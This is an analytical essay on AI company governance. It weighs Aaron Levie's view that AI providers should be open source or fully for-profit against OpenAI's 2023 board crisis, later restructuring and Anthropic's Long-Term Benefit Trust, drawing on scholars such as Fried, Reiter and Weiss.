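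Levie's two options can overlap, since "for-profit" describes who a company works for and "open source" describes how it releases its models. A for-profit company can publish its weights, and so can a charity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Levie's rule makes most sense as a condition on companies that keep their weights private, requiring that the people in charge lose money if the company cuts off its customers.

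"Ambiguously motivated" was a fair description of how OpenAI's board looked to customers. Its charitable purpose was public, but a startup could tell little from a promise to benefit all of humanity about what the directors would do next month. When she resigned, Toner (2023) tried to clarify their motives, writing that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company. WilmerHale's findings later supported her first point. Yet in May 2026 Fried and Reiter still thought that safety had apparently played some part, and allowed that the directors might simply have disliked Altman.

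Nonprofit control only partly caused this confusion. The directors could have explained themselves in November 2023 but chose not to, and a for-profit board can be just as secretive.

### Whether profit protects customers

Levie knew from Starboard's campaign at Box that investors, too, can threaten a company's leadership, and startups' investors have further reasons to disappoint customers. Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that venture capital firms expect most of their investments to fail and count on a few enormous successes to make up for the rest. They therefore often negotiate the power to force the sale of a startup that is doing only moderately well, even if its customers are happy with it, so that they can put their money and attention elsewhere.

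Weiss also describes a kind of deal that appeared in early 2024, in which a large technology company hires a struggling AI startup's staff and pays to license its technology. Amazon reportedly did this with Adept AI, and Google with Character.AI. The startup uses the fee to repay its investors, but its customers' supplier has lost the people who would have built its next product. Levie feared a similar outcome for OpenAI if its researchers left for Microsoft, but in these cases the pursuit of profit caused it.

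Still, a board that answered to investors would probably not have dismissed Altman the way OpenAI's did. It would have had strong reasons to consult Microsoft first and to find out whether the staff would stay. Fried and Reiter likewise doubt that the crisis would have happened under directors accountable to people with money at risk. The profit motive makes a provider less likely to endanger itself suddenly, but it does much less to protect a small customer whose needs are no longer profitable to serve.

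### What customers get from open source

After Altman's return, Levie recorded an episode of the Big Technology Podcast in which a topic was whether the open source movement would now rise. Open source appealed to nervous customers because it could reduce their dependence on a provider. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-4, Khan Academy could in principle have kept its tutor running without OpenAI.

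A startup using an open source model would still have needed someone to run it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that AI models differ from ordinary software because using one takes a lot of computing power, further training to make it useful, and people to deploy and oversee it. Only a few organisations can provide all of these. A startup that downloads a large model will probably rent computers from a cloud company and depend heavily on that company's prices and terms, though it can change cloud companies more easily than it could replace the model.

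Published weights also cover only the models that already exist. A developer can keep its next model private or stop making models. Customers would then have a model that worked as well as before, while their competitors moved on to better ones. In his first post about the crisis, Levie had stressed that startups were relying on OpenAI's "technical velocity", which published weights cannot provide.

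Open source does not free customers from the developer's influence either. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argues for open models because they are cheap and easy to modify, but adds that whoever supplies them can shape the incentives and norms of everyone building on them. Ramaswamy and Perault wrote it for the venture capital firm a16z, which has an interest in cheap models for the startups it funds. Closed models still leave the supplier with more control. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares closed AI to a library that people may enter only on the owner's terms, a complaint much like Levie's about dependence on a board.

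Tan and colleagues propose "public AI", a third option that Levie's rule leaves out. It would consist of computing infrastructure and institutions that keep models available and govern them in the public interest. A business might find a public body slow or vulnerable to political pressure, but public AI is designed to deal with the costs that open source alone leaves to the user.

Open models have become more important to businesses since 2023, and Levie has continued to discuss them. He appeared on the venture investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast to talk about topics including the open source debate and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a time when China was closing the gap with the United States. In a post on X, Levie predicted that businesses would combine the most advanced models with cheaper and more specialised ones, according to Webull's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Says Enterprise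 AI Will Combine Frontier and Lower-Cost Models*. He expected the most advanced models to stay ahead on new uses and to plan complicated work. If he is right, businesses can use open models to protect their routine tasks from a provider's board decisions, but will still depend on those decisions for their hardest tasks as long as the leading companies keep their best weights private.

### People who are not customers

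Levie judged AI companies by how well they serve the businesses that rely on them, but Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* notes that OpenAI gave AI safety as its reason for placing a nonprofit above its business. A model that helps someone commit fraud or build a weapon may suit the paying customer while harming people who have no contract with the provider. A board devoted entirely to customers and investors would have only a weak reason to prevent that harm.

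Open source is no better on this point, and may be worse. Customers like open models because nobody can withdraw them once thousands of people have downloaded them, but this also means nobody can recall one that turns out to be dangerous.

Weiss's analysis partly supports Levie's claim. Under Delaware law, which governs most startups, the directors of an ordinary company may spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will benefit shareholders in the long run, for instance by avoiding lawsuits or bad publicity. Courts rarely question such judgements, so a fully for-profit company can be careful without a special structure. But the law permits this spending without requiring it, and a company may find it expensive if its rivals are less careful.

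A government could require all AI providers to protect the public. Toner and McCauley came to favour regulation after their experience on OpenAI's board. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports their argument that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" could not serve the public good without proper outside rules. They agreed with Levie that the structure had not worked, but for a different reason. Levie's rule alone makes nobody in particular responsible for protecting the public. It would be much more attractive with strong regulation, because the state could take on that job while a provider's board concentrated on its business.

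### Boards that do too much and boards that do too little

Fried and Reiter give the best scholarly support for Levie's view. They argue that directors who choose their own successors and can overrule investors may harm those investors and defeat their own mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after an earlier case.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. Then in July 2021 the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities in response, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the right to keep selling the ice cream in Israel indefinitely,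 although the directors had wanted the licensee's contract to end.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman returned, and Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. The comparison is useful but has weaknesses. If the directors dismissed Altman because they could not trust him, as WilmerHale found, his return was a defeat for them but not necessarily for safety. Two failures are also a small sample, especially since one of the arrangements had run quietly for two decades. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

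*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes nearly the opposite criticism. "Amoral drift" is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way companies gradually give up social commitments under market pressure. The chapter argues that OpenAI carefully protected its board from shareholders, but then gave large stakes to its researchers and Microsoft, who had more power than shareholders. A board can survive an angry shareholder more easily than the loss of its staff and computers. The company's valuation had risen from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares, and Altman once said that without Microsoft's servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed".

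Weiss also thinks that formal control matters less than people suppose. In Weiss's example, a startup's new product would do society 5 units of good as it stands, or 15 with an extra safety feature. An investor threatens to bankrupt the startup by withdrawing its money unless the product goes on sale at once. Directors who care only about society will give in, because 5 units are better than the zero from a bankrupt company. The investor therefore deprives society of 10 units of good without needing a vote on the board.

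Weiss is also not very impressed by OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. Companies like Microsoft often invest to get early access to technology or to sell computing services, and a cap on returns does not restrain that. In one survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

A cap can even discourage spending on safety. Weiss imagines a company worth $100 million with two equal owners. It is considering a safety feature that is equally likely to raise its value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An ordinary owner's half would gain $2.5 million on average. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million would lose $2.5 million on average, bearing the loss without sharing in the gain, and so has a financial reason to vote against the feature.

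These criticisms are compatible, since OpenAI's board was strong enough to dismiss Altman but too weak to keep him out, which may have been worse for customers than either a powerful board or a powerless one. But they lead to different remedies. Levie would remove the mission from the board's responsibilities. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers ways to strengthen the mission, such as tying employees' pay to safety results, before concluding that the public should not leave serious risks to companies' private arrangements. Weiss agrees with Levie that unusual structures can put off investors and talented staff, but regards them as fragile rather than wrong in principle, and thinks famous companies can withstand these drawbacks.

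### OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

OpenAI did not immediately follow Levie's advice. A week after Altman's return, Meyer cited reports that its enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. In December 2024, however, the company announced a plan consistent with Levie's view. Fried and Reiter quote the company as wanting "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Under the plan, the charity would have become a large shareholder without control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on an end to the cap on returns.

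In April 2025 a group including three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the charity, to stop the plan. The following month OpenAI said the charity would keep control after all. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, but Fried and Reiter find that it left most of the charity's power in place.

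The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, and Microsoft 27 percent. Only the foundation can appoint directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can vote to remove up to a third of the board in any year, but the foundation can replace anyone they remove. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not investors' returns, on safety and security matters. A committee of the foundation can block a model's release, even if the model meets the company's risk limits.

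A customer planning around OpenAI's next model therefore still depends on people who may block it for reasons unrelated to sales. Fried and Reiter doubt that these people will cause another crisis soon. Of the directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board, and Altman has regained his seat. OpenAI's rivals have also caught up, so holding back one company would achieve less. But Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over time, as it did at Ben & Jerry's.

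Anthropic is a harder case for Levie because it chose its unusual structure deliberately. It is a public benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic set this up in June 2023, so the roughly 100 OpenAI clients that approached it that November were considering a provider whose structure was also "weird".

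The trust has not deterred investors. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by June it was worth $965 billion. It has also become one of OpenAI's main rivals for business customers. On the evidence so far, "no third way" is wrong as a prediction about which companies can attract money and customers.

Levie could reply that a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Anthropic has not published how large that majority must be. Some decisions may also need either a fifth director's vote or the support of the director whom certain investors elect. Fried and Reiter are confident that the switch makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely, though they admit they do not know why Anthropic has avoided one. Anthropic is a young company, and nobody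 outside it has seen the trustees and investors in a serious fight.

The escape route also makes the trust a weaker safeguard. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that the company and some of its shareholders can sue the trustees, but shareholders are unlikely to sue them for being lax about profitable risks. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had loosened a safety commitment. It had previously paused work on models it might class as dangerous, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable model. This may well reassure business customers, since it makes a sudden halt less likely, but it will not reassure people worried about the models themselves.

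Neither Anthropic nor the restructured OpenAI is open source or fully for-profit in the sense Levie meant in 2023, but he does not appear to have publicly applied his rule to either. When he returned to the Big Technology Podcast in April 2026, he discussed the two companies' competition in coding, business software and AI agents.
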